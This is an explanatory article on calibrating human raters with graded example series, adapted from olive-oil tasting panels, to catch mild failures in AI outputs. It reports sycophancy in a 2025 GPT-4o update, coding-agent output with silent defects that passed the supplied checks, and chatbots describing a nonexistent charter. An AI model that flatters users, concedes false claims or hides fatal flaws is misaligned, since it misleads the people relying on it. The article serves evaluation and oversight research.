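# Training human raters on graded examples to detect subtle failures in AI model outputs

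## What it means to calibrate raters on graded examples

AI developers rely on raters, people who judge model outputs against stated criteria, for example when training a model or testing a new version before release. Raters tend to notice gross failures and miss mild or well-disguised ones. One possible remedy comes from sensory analysis, the assessment of food by taste and smell. Raters study a graded series, a set of examples ordered from faultless to badly faulty, until they reliably notice the defect (the one kind of failure they are learning to find) even when it is mild. Calibrating raters means bringing their judgements into line with one another and with levels agreed beforehand. Olive-oil tasters have a detailed written procedure for this. How to apply it to model outputs is much less settled, because a model failure can't be diluted to make milder examples the way a defective oil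 can.

In April 2025, reviewers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, missed a mild failure. An update to the company's GPT-4o model made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

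Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, a risk the company had discussed for some time, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response and later called that decision wrong.

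The testers had noticed something, but they had no name for the defect and no severity level to give it. It is hard to compare "slightly off" with the previous release, or with what a colleague means by the same words. In an invented example, with illustrative levels and figures, a user asks a model to comment on a business plan that cannot work. A reply at severity level 0 criticises the plan accurately. A level 1 reply might state the fatal flaw in softened terms, a level 3 reply might mention it as a detail to sort out later, and a level 5 reply praises the plan without reservation. Testers who had learned this scale could have reported that typical replies had moved from level 1 to level 3.

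We can only guess whether such a report would have stopped the release. The managers set aside a warning from their testers because the metrics were favourable, and they might have done the same with a number. In the same post, however, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when user tests look good, which gives it more reason to make its testers' impressions comparable.

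### Confident misses

The OpenAI testers felt some unease, but often people feel none. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills who worked with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code largely by itself. Each participant had six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent delivered one correct solution, one with a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one with a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In a billing task, the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. In a timetable task, the code merged classes that merely ran back to back.

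Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable outcome, or 39%. In the other 43, they handed over faulty code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Mean confidence was nearly the same whether they had repaired the defect or missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, so time was a better guide than confidence to whether they had caught it.

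In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks. In 23 tasks the extra effort was generic, such as rerunning the example they already had or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35 they did not see what the evidence meant. Most of the missed defects were therefore missed because people did not know where to look and never produced the evidence. Training that only improves recognition would leave much of that problem in place, which is a reason to teach raters how a particular defect arises as well as what it looks like.

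Feedback may help, but the evidence is weak. After participants saw the results of their three first-round solutions, their repair rate for silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35, while their confidence hardly changed. Since everyone received this feedback, the improvement could have come from practice instead. Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct solution came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive.

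The participants were programmers finishing small tasks, not trained raters, and some were beginners. The researchers had planted the defects. The study is good evidence that confidence is a poor sign of a successful check, but much weaker evidence about the share of defects a professional reviewer would miss.

The number of repairs roughly measures hits, which are defective outputs that the rater flags. The hit rate is the share of defective outputs flagged. The paper also gives no rate for false alarms, which are faultless outputs that the rater flags. Without the false alarm rate, a high hit rate means little, since a rater who flags everything never misses a defect.

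Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition a function's result must meet. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. That means they flagged 49% of the incorrect assertions (their hit rate) and 26% of the correct ones (their false-alarm rate). They had some sensitivity, which is the ability to tell wrong from right, but they also leaned towards accepting what they saw. A rater's criterion is how much evidence the rater wants before flagging something, and it can change while sensitivity stays the same.

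Adding explanations did not help overall. Poor explanations made the programmers less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than no explanation did. This matters for model outputs in general because they often come with a fluent explanation of why they are right.

The last quantity needed is the base rate, the share of outputs that have the defect. A rater who seems tolerable in a balanced test can be close to useless when defects are rare. In this experiment the base rate was 50%. If only 20 assertions in 1,000 were wrong in ordinary use, and the programmers' two rates stayed the same, they would flag about 10 of the wrong assertions and about 255 of the correct ones.

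### The olive-oil procedure

Virgin olive oil is classified partly by its smell and taste, which a panel of people measures. The International Olive Council, an intergovernmental body that issues standards for olive products, sets out in its *Guide for the selection, training and quality control* (2024) how a panel leader should choose and prepare these people. This ninth revision replaced a year-old version under the Council's *Decision No. DEC III.5/120-VI/2024* (2024).

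After an interview about health, interest and free time, the work begins with four oils, each with one strong characteristic. Typically, three have a defect (fusty, winey or rancid) and the fourth is bitter, which is normal in sound oil. The leader dilutes each oil in a medium, either refined oil or paraffin, halving the concentration at every step until two successive samples are indistinguishable from the plain medium. The leader then takes the seven samples with concentrations just above those two.

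Candidates smell up to eight pairs of glasses in random order. In seven pairs, one glass holds a diluted sample and the other holds plain medium. In the remaining pair, both glasses hold plain medium, as a small check on false alarms. For each pair, the candidate says only whether the two glasses are the same or different, without having to name the smell. A candidate's detection threshold is the weakest sample they can tell from the medium, provided they can't distinguish the next weaker one. If a candidate reports a difference between the two plain glasses, or detects a weak sample after missing a stronger one, the leader repeats the tests.

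The leader also needs a threshold for the whole group. To find it, the leader plots a curve of the percentage of correct answers at each concentration and reads off the concentration at which 75% are correct, which is 0.39% in the guide's worked example for rancid oil. The 75% mark makes sense for a question with two possible answers, where guessing alone would be right about half the time. A rater of model outputs usually sees one output and either flags it or lets it pass, so the detection threshold is the severity level at which the rater flags the defect half the time. A rater who is ready to flag anything will seem better at detecting defects than they are, so the threshold needs to be reported with the false-alarm rate.

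The group threshold is the basis for a finer series of 12 glasses used to select tasters. The tenth glass has the threshold concentration, C₁₀, and the others follow the formula C₁₀ × 1.5ⁿ, with n running from 9 for the strongest glass down to −2 for the weakest. For the rancid oil, the strongest glass has a concentration of 14.99%, the ninth 0.58%, the tenth 0.39% and the last 0.17%. The group can't reliably detect the defect in the two weakest. Even with oil, somebody had to find out which steps suit which attribute. Bitterness fades quickly on dilution, so the International Olive Council recommends fixed steps of 8 percentage points for it, from 91% down to 3%.

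The selection test works as follows:

1. The candidate smells the 12 glasses in order, beginning with the weakest, tries to remember their intensities, and leaves the room.
2. The leader takes one glass out, closes the gap and puts the glass at the end of the row.
3. The candidate returns and puts the glass back where it belongs, smelling and comparing as often as necessary.
4. The test continues with three more glasses from the same series, and then with the other attributes, for 16 placements in all.

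The score for a placement is the square of the error in places. A candidate who puts glass 10 in position 7 and glass 2 in position 3, and gets the other two glasses right, scores 9 + 1 = 10 for that attribute. An error of more than three places means immediate rejection, and so does a total above 34 over the 16 placements. The cut-off is calculated so that someone who recognises only the rough region of the series, and places glasses at random within it, should have no more than a 5% chance of scoring below 34. The leader then takes the remaining candidates with the lowest scores.

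The current guide advises starting with two to three times as many candidates as the panel needs. The International Olive Council's *Guide for the selection, training and monitoring* (2007) specified 25 candidates for 12 places, with the same dilution factor and cut-off. Candidates in 2007 smelled and tasted the samples. The current test is mostly limited to smelling, which saves material and tires people less.

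Much of this is selection, so it does not prove that training lowers thresholds. The series of 12 glasses identifies people who already discriminate well, and a person who cannot smell rancidity at low concentrations does not belong on the panel. Training comes afterwards, and the Council recommends about 40 hours of it, especially for a new panel. Tasters assess oils alone, then discuss their difficulties with the leader until they all use the scale in the same way. They practise on reference materials, which are oils with an assigned value for each attribute, and compare their own scores with those values. The equivalent for model outputs is a reference example, which has an agreed severity level that raters can compare new outputs with.

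The leader's dilution determines a glass's place in the row, but the intensity assigned to a reference oil comes from the judgement of other tasters. Under the International Olive Council's *Internal quality control guidelines for sensory analysis laboratories* (2026), a laboratory with no certified material or leftover proficiency-test samples prepares its own and has them characterised by comparison with at least three accredited panels. The guidelines distinguish precision, whether a taster's scores agree with each other, from trueness, whether they agree with the accepted value. A duplicate sample can reveal poor precision, but detecting that a taster is consistently wrong requires a sample with a reference value.

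### What a model output lacks

The selection test requires a single measurable quantity, steps of known size, a faultless sample, and a known right answer. Model outputs meet some of these conditions much better than others.

**A single quantity.** AI outputs have no single quantity to vary. The leader changes only the concentration of rancid oil. Someone who rewrites an accurate reply about the business plan to make it more flattering will also change its length, its tone and the facts it mentions, and a rater may learn to react to any of these. It also isn't clear that there is one thing to increase. OpenAI's account included both flattering a user and urging an impulsive decision under sycophancy, and neither is a stronger form of the other. There are substitutes for the missing quantity, but each has to be justified.

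**Steps of known size** are also missing, though the examples can often be put in order. Most people would agree that unreserved praise for a hopeless plan is worse than softened criticism. But the distance from level 1 to level 2 may not equal the distance from level 3 to level 4. The olive-oil score treats every one-place error alike, which is reasonable when each glass is 1.5 times as strong as the next. If the steps are unequal, two raters could get the same score even though one made a trivial error and the other a serious one.

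**A faultless sample** is available for some tasks. Short programs with complete requirements can be correct, and Dissanayake and colleagues had correct solutions for comparison. Level 0 in the business-plan example is harder because the writer has to know why the plan fails. Glasses of refined oil are also much alike, whereas there are many good ways to say why a plan fails.

Someone who plants a defect in a model output knows it is there. For outputs from ordinary use, people have to supply the reference label, which is the judgement treated as correct when training or testing raters. The reference values used to train olive oil tasters also come from people, but those people first passed a tasting test whose answers were set by how much each sample was diluted. Experts who label model outputs usually haven't passed a comparable test, so they could agree on a label because they all missed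 the same defect.

Some planted defects have no milder version. The timetable error in *Looks Fine to Me* was a single wrong comparison sign, which is either in the code or not. It was nevertheless the hardest defect in the study. Participants repaired it in 8% of cases, against 75% for the ignored refunds, a gap the researchers had not anticipated in their pilot. A failure can be subtle because there is little of it, as in a weak dilution, or because it is well hidden, and ordering examples by severity accounts only for the amount. Trials with raters are needed to measure how hard an example is to spot.

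A written example can go to any number of raters unchanged, whereas the International Olive Council notes that reference oils are awkward to use because tasting takes large quantities and the samples change in storage. But a written example is harder to reuse with the same rater. A taster can be given the same oil again under a new code without knowing it, while a rater who has seen a reply about a particular business plan will probably recognise it.

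### Two meanings of onset

Where a defect "first appears" can mean a level of severity or a place in a sequence. On a severity scale, it is the mildest level a rater can detect, which the dilution tests measure. In a long output or a series of actions, it is the first faulty step. A glass of oil has no equivalent of that step, because the defect is spread evenly through it.

A rater's detection threshold affects which step he or she marks as the first faulty one, so the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that the user with the hopeless business plan argues with the model over twelve replies. The first faulty step is the fourth reply, where the model drops an objection after the user pushes back. That is a level 1 failure, and by the ninth reply the model has drifted to level 3. A rater who only notices failures from level 3 up will probably mark the ninth reply, even after reading carefully.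 Practice with mild examples might correct this, but more practice with long conversations would not.

Conversely, a rater with an excellent threshold for mild defects may still misidentify where a large error began. Suppose a model builds a financial forecast in twenty steps and at step 5 enters monthly costs as if they were yearly. Every later calculation is correct given the wrong figure, and the first visible sign of the mistake is an implausible profit at step 20. The rater may blame step 20, because finding the error at step 5 requires tracing the profit back to the wrong cost figure.

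## Choosing what to grade when failures have no single scale

Suppose the user with the hopeless business plan wants to sell meal boxes for less than they cost to make and deliver, and wrongly believes the business needs no food licence. (The case and its figures are invented.) A "licence reply" explains the loss on every box but agrees that no licence is needed. A "flattering reply" gets both points right but calls the user a born entrepreneur. A "silent reply" is sober and contains nothing false, but never mentions the loss. Many people would call all three sycophantic. To rank them, a rater has to decide how much flattery is as bad as a missing warning, and the replies themselves don't determine that.

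An olive-oil panel leader raises the concentration of one defective oil, but someone writing a graded series of AI replies has to choose what to increase. Even the simple scale from level 0 to level 5 is ambiguous, because levels 1 and 3 concern how plainly a reply states the fatal flaw, while level 5 concerns praise. A writer following it would probably add compliments at every level, so a rater who had learned only to spot compliments would seem well trained.

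### How sycophancy comes apart

Agreement and flattery seem to depend on different processes inside language models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim, and sycophantic praise as exaggerated compliments to the user, whether or not the model's answer is right. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a model that confirms this and calls the user brilliant does both. The team used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and kept only those that the model answered correctly when the user had expressed no opinion, so ignorance could not explain a wrong answer.

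They then averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, with and without each behaviour. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and adding a multiple of it to the activations strengthens the behaviour. Strengthening false agreement made the model concede more false claims but barely changed how often it praised the user, and strengthening praise barely changed how often it agreed. The pattern held in three models from two families. An update could therefore make a model more flattering without making it more willing to concede false claims.

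Raters could still use a single scale for failures with different causes, just as one thermometer measures fevers with different causes. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is adopting the user's position, from praise, which is judging the position or its author favourably. The two are easier to separate in arithmetic than in comments on someone's work. Most of the sycophantic praise in that study exaggerated the quality of users' contributions. If a user wrongly thinks a plan is good and the model calls it brilliant, the same sentence flatters the user and agrees with a false claim.

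In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) suggested that several different combinations of personality traits can produce sycophancy. They drew the traits from HEXACO, a description of human personality with six main traits. One proposed combination is flexibility, sentimentality and a lack of curiosity, which should produce agreement without probing. Another is social confidence, patience and a lack of modesty, which should produce tactful flattery. If they are right, two equally sycophantic replies could have little in common.

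There is little evidence for these recipes. Jain and colleagues found that in four small models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, the direction for sycophancy most resembled the one for extraversion. It also resembled the direction for honesty and humility. They attribute this second resemblance to modesty, but the flattery recipe calls for low modesty. Resemblance between directions does not show that a trait causes sycophancy, and they had not yet run tests that could show this.

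Evidence from people's ratings is more useful for choosing a scale. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked participants to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on a set of statements. Over three studies with 877 people, the researchers arrived at eight statements in three groups. Uncritical agreement covers whether the chatbot supported the user's view, disagreed or questioned assumptions. Obsequiousness covers excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor. Excitement covers enthusiasm for the conversation and the user.

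In the second study, the correlations between these groups ranged from 0.27 to 0.62. The groups overlap enough for Rehani and colleagues to infer an underlying sycophancy, but at a correlation of 0.27, many replies are still high on one and low on another. The choice of conversations may also have raised the correlations, because the researchers had instructed one set of chatbots to be both agreeable and flattering and another to challenge the user.

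Including excitement in a combined score is awkward because participants associated it with favourable impressions of the chatbot. Suppose a developer averages the scores for the eight statements, each rated from 1 to 5. A flat, honest rejection of the meal-box plan scores 1 on every statement. An equally honest but enthusiastic rejection scores 5 on the two excitement statements and 1 on the rest, for an average of 2. A flat endorsement of the plan scores 5 on the three agreement statements and 1 on the rest, for an average of 2.5. The enthusiastic rejection is faultless in substance, yet its average is closer to the endorsement's than to the flat rejection's.

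### Judging how bad a failure is

Even when raters agree that a reply is sycophantic, its severity can depend on several things. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) calls a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue (such as a belief or a wish for approval), the response shifts towards that cue, and the shift makes the response less sound. A reply that comforts an embarrassed speaker and still suggests improvements does not meet the last condition, so it is not sycophantic.

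Li and colleagues then rate the severity of a sycophantic response as low, medium or high, considering both epistemic harm (how far it departs from truth, evidence and proper correction) and real-world impact. In one case, ChatGPT gave way completely when a user challenged its suggestion, and praised the user's judgement without any sign of having reconsidered. They judged the epistemic harm high and the impact low, and rated the response medium overall. In another case, ChatGPT accepted a user's assumption about having several strong interviews to draw on. They rated this response low, although they thought it more likely to influence a decision.

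The guidelines describe the levels in words but give no formula for combining harm with impact. Going by the worse of the two would have made the first case high. Li and colleagues describe their levels as "qualitative guidelines rather than empirically validated thresholds". Their pilot with 48 invented conversations tested the yes-or-no conditions, not the severity levels, so it doesn't show whether raters would agree on a level.

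The harm a failure does also depends on the user's situation, which makes a graded series harder to build. The same omission may do little harm to a user who is daydreaming and great harm to one who is about to borrow against a house. If severity levels depend on the stakes, raters can't tell the level from the output alone. It seems better to grade the output without regard to stakes and to flag failures at a lower severity where mistakes would do more harm.

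People also weigh kinds of error differently, and the weights move. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, showed 25 university students descriptions of photographs in Chinese. Each faulty description differed from a correct one by a single character, which changed a person's gender or age, or the colour or type of their clothing. The students rated its quality from 0 to 100 while looking at either the photograph or a correct description. These are the estimated averages, and a lower score means that the students judged the error worse:

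| Error | With the photograph | With a correct description |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 26 |
| Clothing colour | 33 | 38 |
| Age | 53 | 51 |
| Clothing type | 53 | 59 |

The amount of changed text was the same each time, but descriptions with the wrong gender scored about half as high as those with the wrong age. Seeing the photograph made errors of colour and clothing type seem worse but did not change how the errors ranked.

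Sun and colleagues had expected to reproduce the order that van Miltenburg and colleagues found in 2020, in which colour errors were the worst, followed by gender, clothing type and age. They suggest that their results may have differed because they worked in a laboratory while the earlier study used crowdworkers, or because the earlier participants saw a correct description beside the photograph. A developer can't assume that severity weights from one task will suit another. The experiment used captions with one error each, so it doesn't directly show how people would weigh flattery against a missing warning.

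### A separate scale for each defect

One option is to grade narrower failures separately instead of grading sycophancy as a whole. In the olive-oil guide, the panel leader similarly prepares separate dilutions for fusty, winey and rancid oil. For the meal-box plan, raters could use separate scales for how far a reply understates the fatal flaw, how much it flatters the user, and how readily it accepts false claims.

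Li and colleagues offer a starting list of ways in which a response can give way to a user:

- It directly endorses a false or unsupported claim.
- It builds on a doubtful assumption without examining it.
- It offers praise or reassurance in place of a correction.
- It changes its position under pressure, without new evidence.

Paired replies can help to isolate a defect. In one pair, a user complains that their adviser is overreacting and says their paper's introduction is already clear enough for a top conference. One reply mentions the introduction's strengths but recommends checking it against reviewers' likely objections. The other agrees that the adviser is too cautious and advises against spending much time revising. Both acknowledge the user's opinion, but only the second leaves out a necessary caution. A rater who studies such pairs has less reason to treat friendliness as the defect.

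Narrow scales make examples easier to write and a rater's mistakes easier to explain, but they take more work because each needs its own series, training and test. A defect can also be too narrow to grade. In the arithmetic experiment, a model either echoed the wrong answer or didn't, so there was no mild version. Anyone writing a series about false concessions would have to vary something else, such as how firmly the reply endorses the claim, and then show that raters regard firmer endorsement as worse.

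A list of narrow defects can also miss failures that aren't on it. Raters who grade only flattery and false claims would pass the silent reply. Asking them at the end whether anything else is wrong lets them report the problem, but doesn't give it a severity level.

### Adding up weighted errors

Translation evaluators often use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a scheme that records different kinds of error separately and then combines them into a single penalty. An evaluator marks each error in a translation and gives it a type, such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and a severity, such as minor or major. Each severity has a weight, and the translation's penalty is the sum of its errors' weights, usually adjusted for the length of the text. Users can choose their own weights, commonly 1 for a minor error and 5 for a major one.

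An equivalent scheme for the business plan might count each needless compliment as minor and the missing warning as major, so that five compliments would carry the same penalty as the missing warning. That ratio may be wrong, but anyone can see it and dispute it. Because the evaluator has recorded the type of each failure, a developer who later changes the weights can recalculate every total without having anyone reread the outputs.

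The total is less suitable for finding a rater's detection threshold, because a penalty of 5 can mean many small faults or a single serious one, and a rater may notice one type and miss the other. The context dependence that Sun and colleagues found is also a reason to test the weights on the task at hand.

Omissions are generally harder to spot in answers to questions than in translations, where the source text shows what is missing. An evaluator has no source text to compare with the reply that doesn't mention the loss, so they can mark the omission only after working out that the boxes sell at a loss. Before marking starts, somebody should write down what an adequate answer to each question must contain.

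### Inferring one scale from many judgements

Instead of choosing weights, a developer can ask several raters several questions about each output and infer a scale from the pattern of answers. The many-facet Rasch model is a statistical method for this. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, applied it to ratings of 1,600 machine-written news summaries. Eight people had rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. In words, the equation is:

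log[P(c+1)/P(c)] = output level − rater strictness − item difficulty − category step

P(c) is the probability that a rater chooses category c, and P(c+1) is the probability of choosing the next category up. The ratio P(c+1)/P(c) is the odds of the higher category against the lower one. Taking the logarithm of this ratio lets the influences on the right side of the equation be added and subtracted in the same unit, the logit.

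- The output level is the output's place on the inferred scale. In this study it is the quality of a summary.
- Rater strictness is the rater's steady tendency to judge harshly. The equation subtracts the same amount from every judgement that rater makes.
- An item is one of the questions that raters answer about an output. Its difficulty is how hard it is for any output to get a high score on that question.
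- The category step is the additional hurdle between two neighbouring answers. Moving from 4 to 5 may take more than moving from 2 to 3.

Suppose a reply to the meal-box user has a level of 1.0, the rater's strictness is 0.5, the item's difficulty is 0.2 and the step from 3 to 4 is 0.3. Subtracting the last three values from the first gives 0, so the rater is as likely to choose 4 as 3. For a rater who is one logit stricter, the result is −1 and the odds of 4 against 3 fall to about 0.37. When choosing between those two scores, this rater picks 4 about 27% of the time.

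Software estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit the ratings. The estimates can then correct for an output having gone to strict raters, but only if the raters' assignments overlap. If one group rates only the first hundred replies and another only the second hundred, low scores could be due to either strict raters or poor replies.

The meaning of a large rater term depends on the direction of the scale. In the summary study, high scores are good, so a rater with a large term is strict. If high categories mean more of a defect, a rater with a large term is reluctant to report it. Researchers call the term "severity" in both cases, so a "severe" rater may be one who flags fewer defects.

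Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a scale that runs in this second direction. Their data are 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated with a ten-item hate-speech instrument. The items cover sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior or superior status, attack or defence, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, and whether the comment is hate speech overall. The instrument's designers first described a continuum from supportive or neutral speech through disrespect, insult and dehumanisation to calls for violence and genocide, and each item measures part of it. A comment needs only a low level on this continuum to count as disrespectful and a very high one to count as a call for genocide, so the items' estimated difficulties should follow that order.

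Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models answer the same items and compared the results with the scale derived from human ratings. When ratings fit the equation badly, they treat this as information about the items, the raters or the construct (the property the instrument is meant to measure), rather than adding terms until the equation fits. An item whose answers don't follow the scale may be poorly worded or may measure something else.

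One sign of trouble is an item whose category steps are out of order. The steps should rise, so that "strongly agree" takes a higher level of the quality being measured than "agree". If two steps are in the wrong order, the answer between them is not the most likely one at any level. The instrument's designers had already found this in people's answers to the genocide item and reduced its five answers to two. The steps were also badly out of order in the language models' answers on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. Yet the models agreed well with one another on violence, so good agreement does not show that the answer categories work.

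Another sign is that different raters apply the same item differently. In 30 of 90 pairings of a language model with an item, the model's ratings differed significantly from what its general tendency predicted. All nine models applied the overall hate-speech label more readily than expected, and most applied the extreme items less readily. When asked whether a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was dehumanising, 65% of people but 22% of the models said yes. Even so, the two scales ranked the comments very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The overall ranking can therefore be sound even when two groups understand some items differently.

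This method suits hate speech better than sycophancy. Someone who calls for the killing of a group has almost certainly also been disrespectful to it, so the milder items tend to apply when the extreme ones do. Silence and flattery, as forms of sycophancy, are not related in this way. An instrument that covers both may place a silent reply and a flattering one at the same middling level, and only the poor fit of individual answers will show that they differ.

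### Checks before assuming one scale

Before writing a full series of graded examples, a developer can test most simply whether the replies fit a single scale by asking several raters to rank the same dozen or so replies separately from best to worst. The set should include replies that fail in different ways, such as by flattery or omission. If raters disagree only about the order of replies they rank close together, they probably share a scale and differ through carelessness or fine judgement. If they split over whether flattery is worse than omission, they are weighing different things. Agreement supports a single scale but doesn't prove it, because all the raters may be ignoring the same defect.

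Another check is to look for circular comparisons. The rater sees two replies at a time and chooses the worse. Suppose the rater finds the licence reply worse than the flattering reply because a false legal claim could lead to a fine, the flattering reply worse than the silent one because it encourages the user, and the silent reply worse than the licence reply because it hides the loss. No single scale can represent these choices, because the rater has changed the standard from pair to pair.

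Some circles occur by chance. A rater who guessed on all three pairs would produce a circle one time in four. Six replies make 20 possible sets of three, so guessing would produce about five circles on average. Having raters judge some pairs again on another day helps separate guesses from settled preferences.

The developer should look for circles within each rater's choices before pooling them, because the pooled choices can form a circle even when no single rater's do. Suppose one rater's order, from worst to best, is licence, flattering, silent. A second rater's is flattering, silent, licence, and a third's is silent, licence, flattering. Each rater is consistent, but by two votes to one the group finds the licence reply worse than the flattering one, the flattering one worse than the silent one, and the silent one worse than the licence reply. The absence of circles does not prove that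 there is only one dimension, since a rater who always counts one missing warning as equal to three compliments will never produce a circle. Paired comparisons can also help place examples on a scale, but only once there is reason to think the scale exists.

With enough ratings, the developer can also check how well the items fit a Rasch model. The model gives an expected score for each answer, and the residual is the difference between the actual and expected scores. Infit and outfit are two averages of the squared residuals, scaled so that a value near 1 matches the model's predictions. Outfit is more sensitive to a few very surprising answers. Cong and colleagues used the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5 to identify poorly fitting raters, and analysts apply the same statistics to items. A value well above 1.5 means that the answers are more erratic than the model predicts, and one below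 0.5 means that they are more regular than it predicts.

These averages can look normal even when an important difference remains. In the summary study, the residuals for both people and language models had an average near 0 and the expected spread. But when Cong and colleagues split the judgements at each group's median residual, 75% of the consistency judgements were in the harder half for the language models, against 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the language models and 57% for people. They caution that a large residual may reflect disagreement between raters, a poorly fitting equation or some structure the equation leaves out. For a sycophancy instrument, it is worth checking whether the residuals on the flattery items rise and fall together, because if they do, flattery probably needs its own scale.

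### One cut-off or several

One objection to a single scale is that it doesn't show developers what to fix. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, and the same fix may not work for both. A developer can't tell from a score of 3 whether to reduce flattery or restore missing warnings. The score can also stay the same when a new version flatters less but omits more warnings.

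Raters must decide whether to flag an output, and managers must decide whether to release a model. Both decisions need a cut-off. If the developer doesn't specify how to weigh different defects against each other, each rater may do it privately, where others can't criticize the weighting. This is a good reason to make the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't require a single severity scale. A developer can set a cut-off on each narrow scale and flag an output that exceeds any of them.

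Under that rule, false alarms accumulate across scales. With four scales and a false-alarm rate of 5% on each, raters would flag about 19% of faultless outputs if the errors were independent. The developer would have to either accept more false alarms or require stronger evidence on each scale and miss more mild failures. The rule also doesn't determine which of two models is better when one flatters more and the other omits more. That comparison requires weighting the scales, and people with different priorities may reasonably choose different weights.

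For training, as opposed to release decisions, a narrow scale has a stronger case than a combined one, because a detection threshold means little unless the severity levels differ in one known respect. A developer can combine the results later. A combined scale would be reasonable if raters ranked mixed examples in the same order and the items fitted a single scale, but the evidence on sycophancy so far gives little reason to assume this in advance.

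For the business plan, the defect to grade could be understating the fatal flaw. The descriptions of the levels can stay as they are, but the level depends on the missing reservation, not the number of compliments. The silent reply then belongs near the top of the scale despite its sober tone. The flattering reply and the licence reply both belong at level 0, and raters record the flattery and the false claim separately. The scale's name should refer to the flaw, since calling it a scale of sycophancy would be misleading.

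## Building the series of examples

The replies in a graded series should differ in how far they understate the fatal flaw and in as little else as possible. Suppose the meal boxes sell for $9 and cost $12 to make and deliver. A writer could keep the rest of the reply fixed and change only the sentence about price. (The prices, the sentences and all later figures for this example are invented.)

| Severity level | Sentence about price |
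|---|---|
| 0 | You lose $3 on every box, so the plan can't work at this price. |
| 1 | You would probably lose a little on each box, so the price needs another look. |
| 2 | The margin on each box looks tight. |
| 3 | You can fine-tune the price once orders are coming in. |
| 4 | (none) |
| 5 | The price is right, and you're ready to launch. |

This order is a guess. Some people will find "looks tight" worse than saying nothing, because there is no margin. The writer also needs many more replies than these six, on many plans. The writer can collect them from ordinary use, insert errors by hand, or have a model generate them.

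### Failures from ordinary use

Replies that a model gave to real users contain failures that are hard to spot in the same ways as those raters will see at work. But the collector can't control how many examples fall at each level, and may find hundreds of accurate replies, a few severe failures and almost nothing at level 1.

Choosing examples from a larger pool can widen the gap in severity between them. *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of emotional support after verbal harassment, started with 50 harassing comments that the language model GPT-4o had rated for severity. The researchers kept three mild and three severe comments, taking length and linguistic features into account, and used none of the moderate ones. When 604 people rated the comments, their ratings agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's (the intraclass correlation was 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement). This is reassuring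 about the two ends of the scale, but it is little evidence of whether people and GPT-4o would agree on two neighbouring mild comments.

A developer can avoid much of the difficulty of labelling collected failures by building a false premise into the question. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked four chatbots about laws, documents and events that did not exist, so any answer that treated them as real was wrong. Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, described the changes that a fictitious UNESCO charter on AI education had introduced. Google's Gemini correctly denied that the charter existed but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the problem in Gemini's answer.

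One question had produced a gross failure and a subtler one, both in a model's own words. Similarly, a developer could send the meal-box plan to several models many times and sort the replies. The developer knows the flaw in advance because it is in the plan, but can't get a level 2 reply on demand and may have to read a lot of replies to find one.

### Errors inserted by hand

Editing a good reply by hand settles the reference label and lets the writer create an example at a level the series lacks. But the edited reply may not resemble anything a model would produce.

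Some artificial errors are far too easy to spot. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, took a response that a model had written for one request and showed it under another. Annotators rated the misplaced response below the one paired with it more than 97% of the time. This is a sensible way to check that people are paying attention, but it can't be used to find the mildest defect they notice. Annotators also reported more factual errors in the misplaced responses, although their instructions told them to judge facts independently of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression affected the other judgements. Raters trained on crude errors may learn to react to that general impression.

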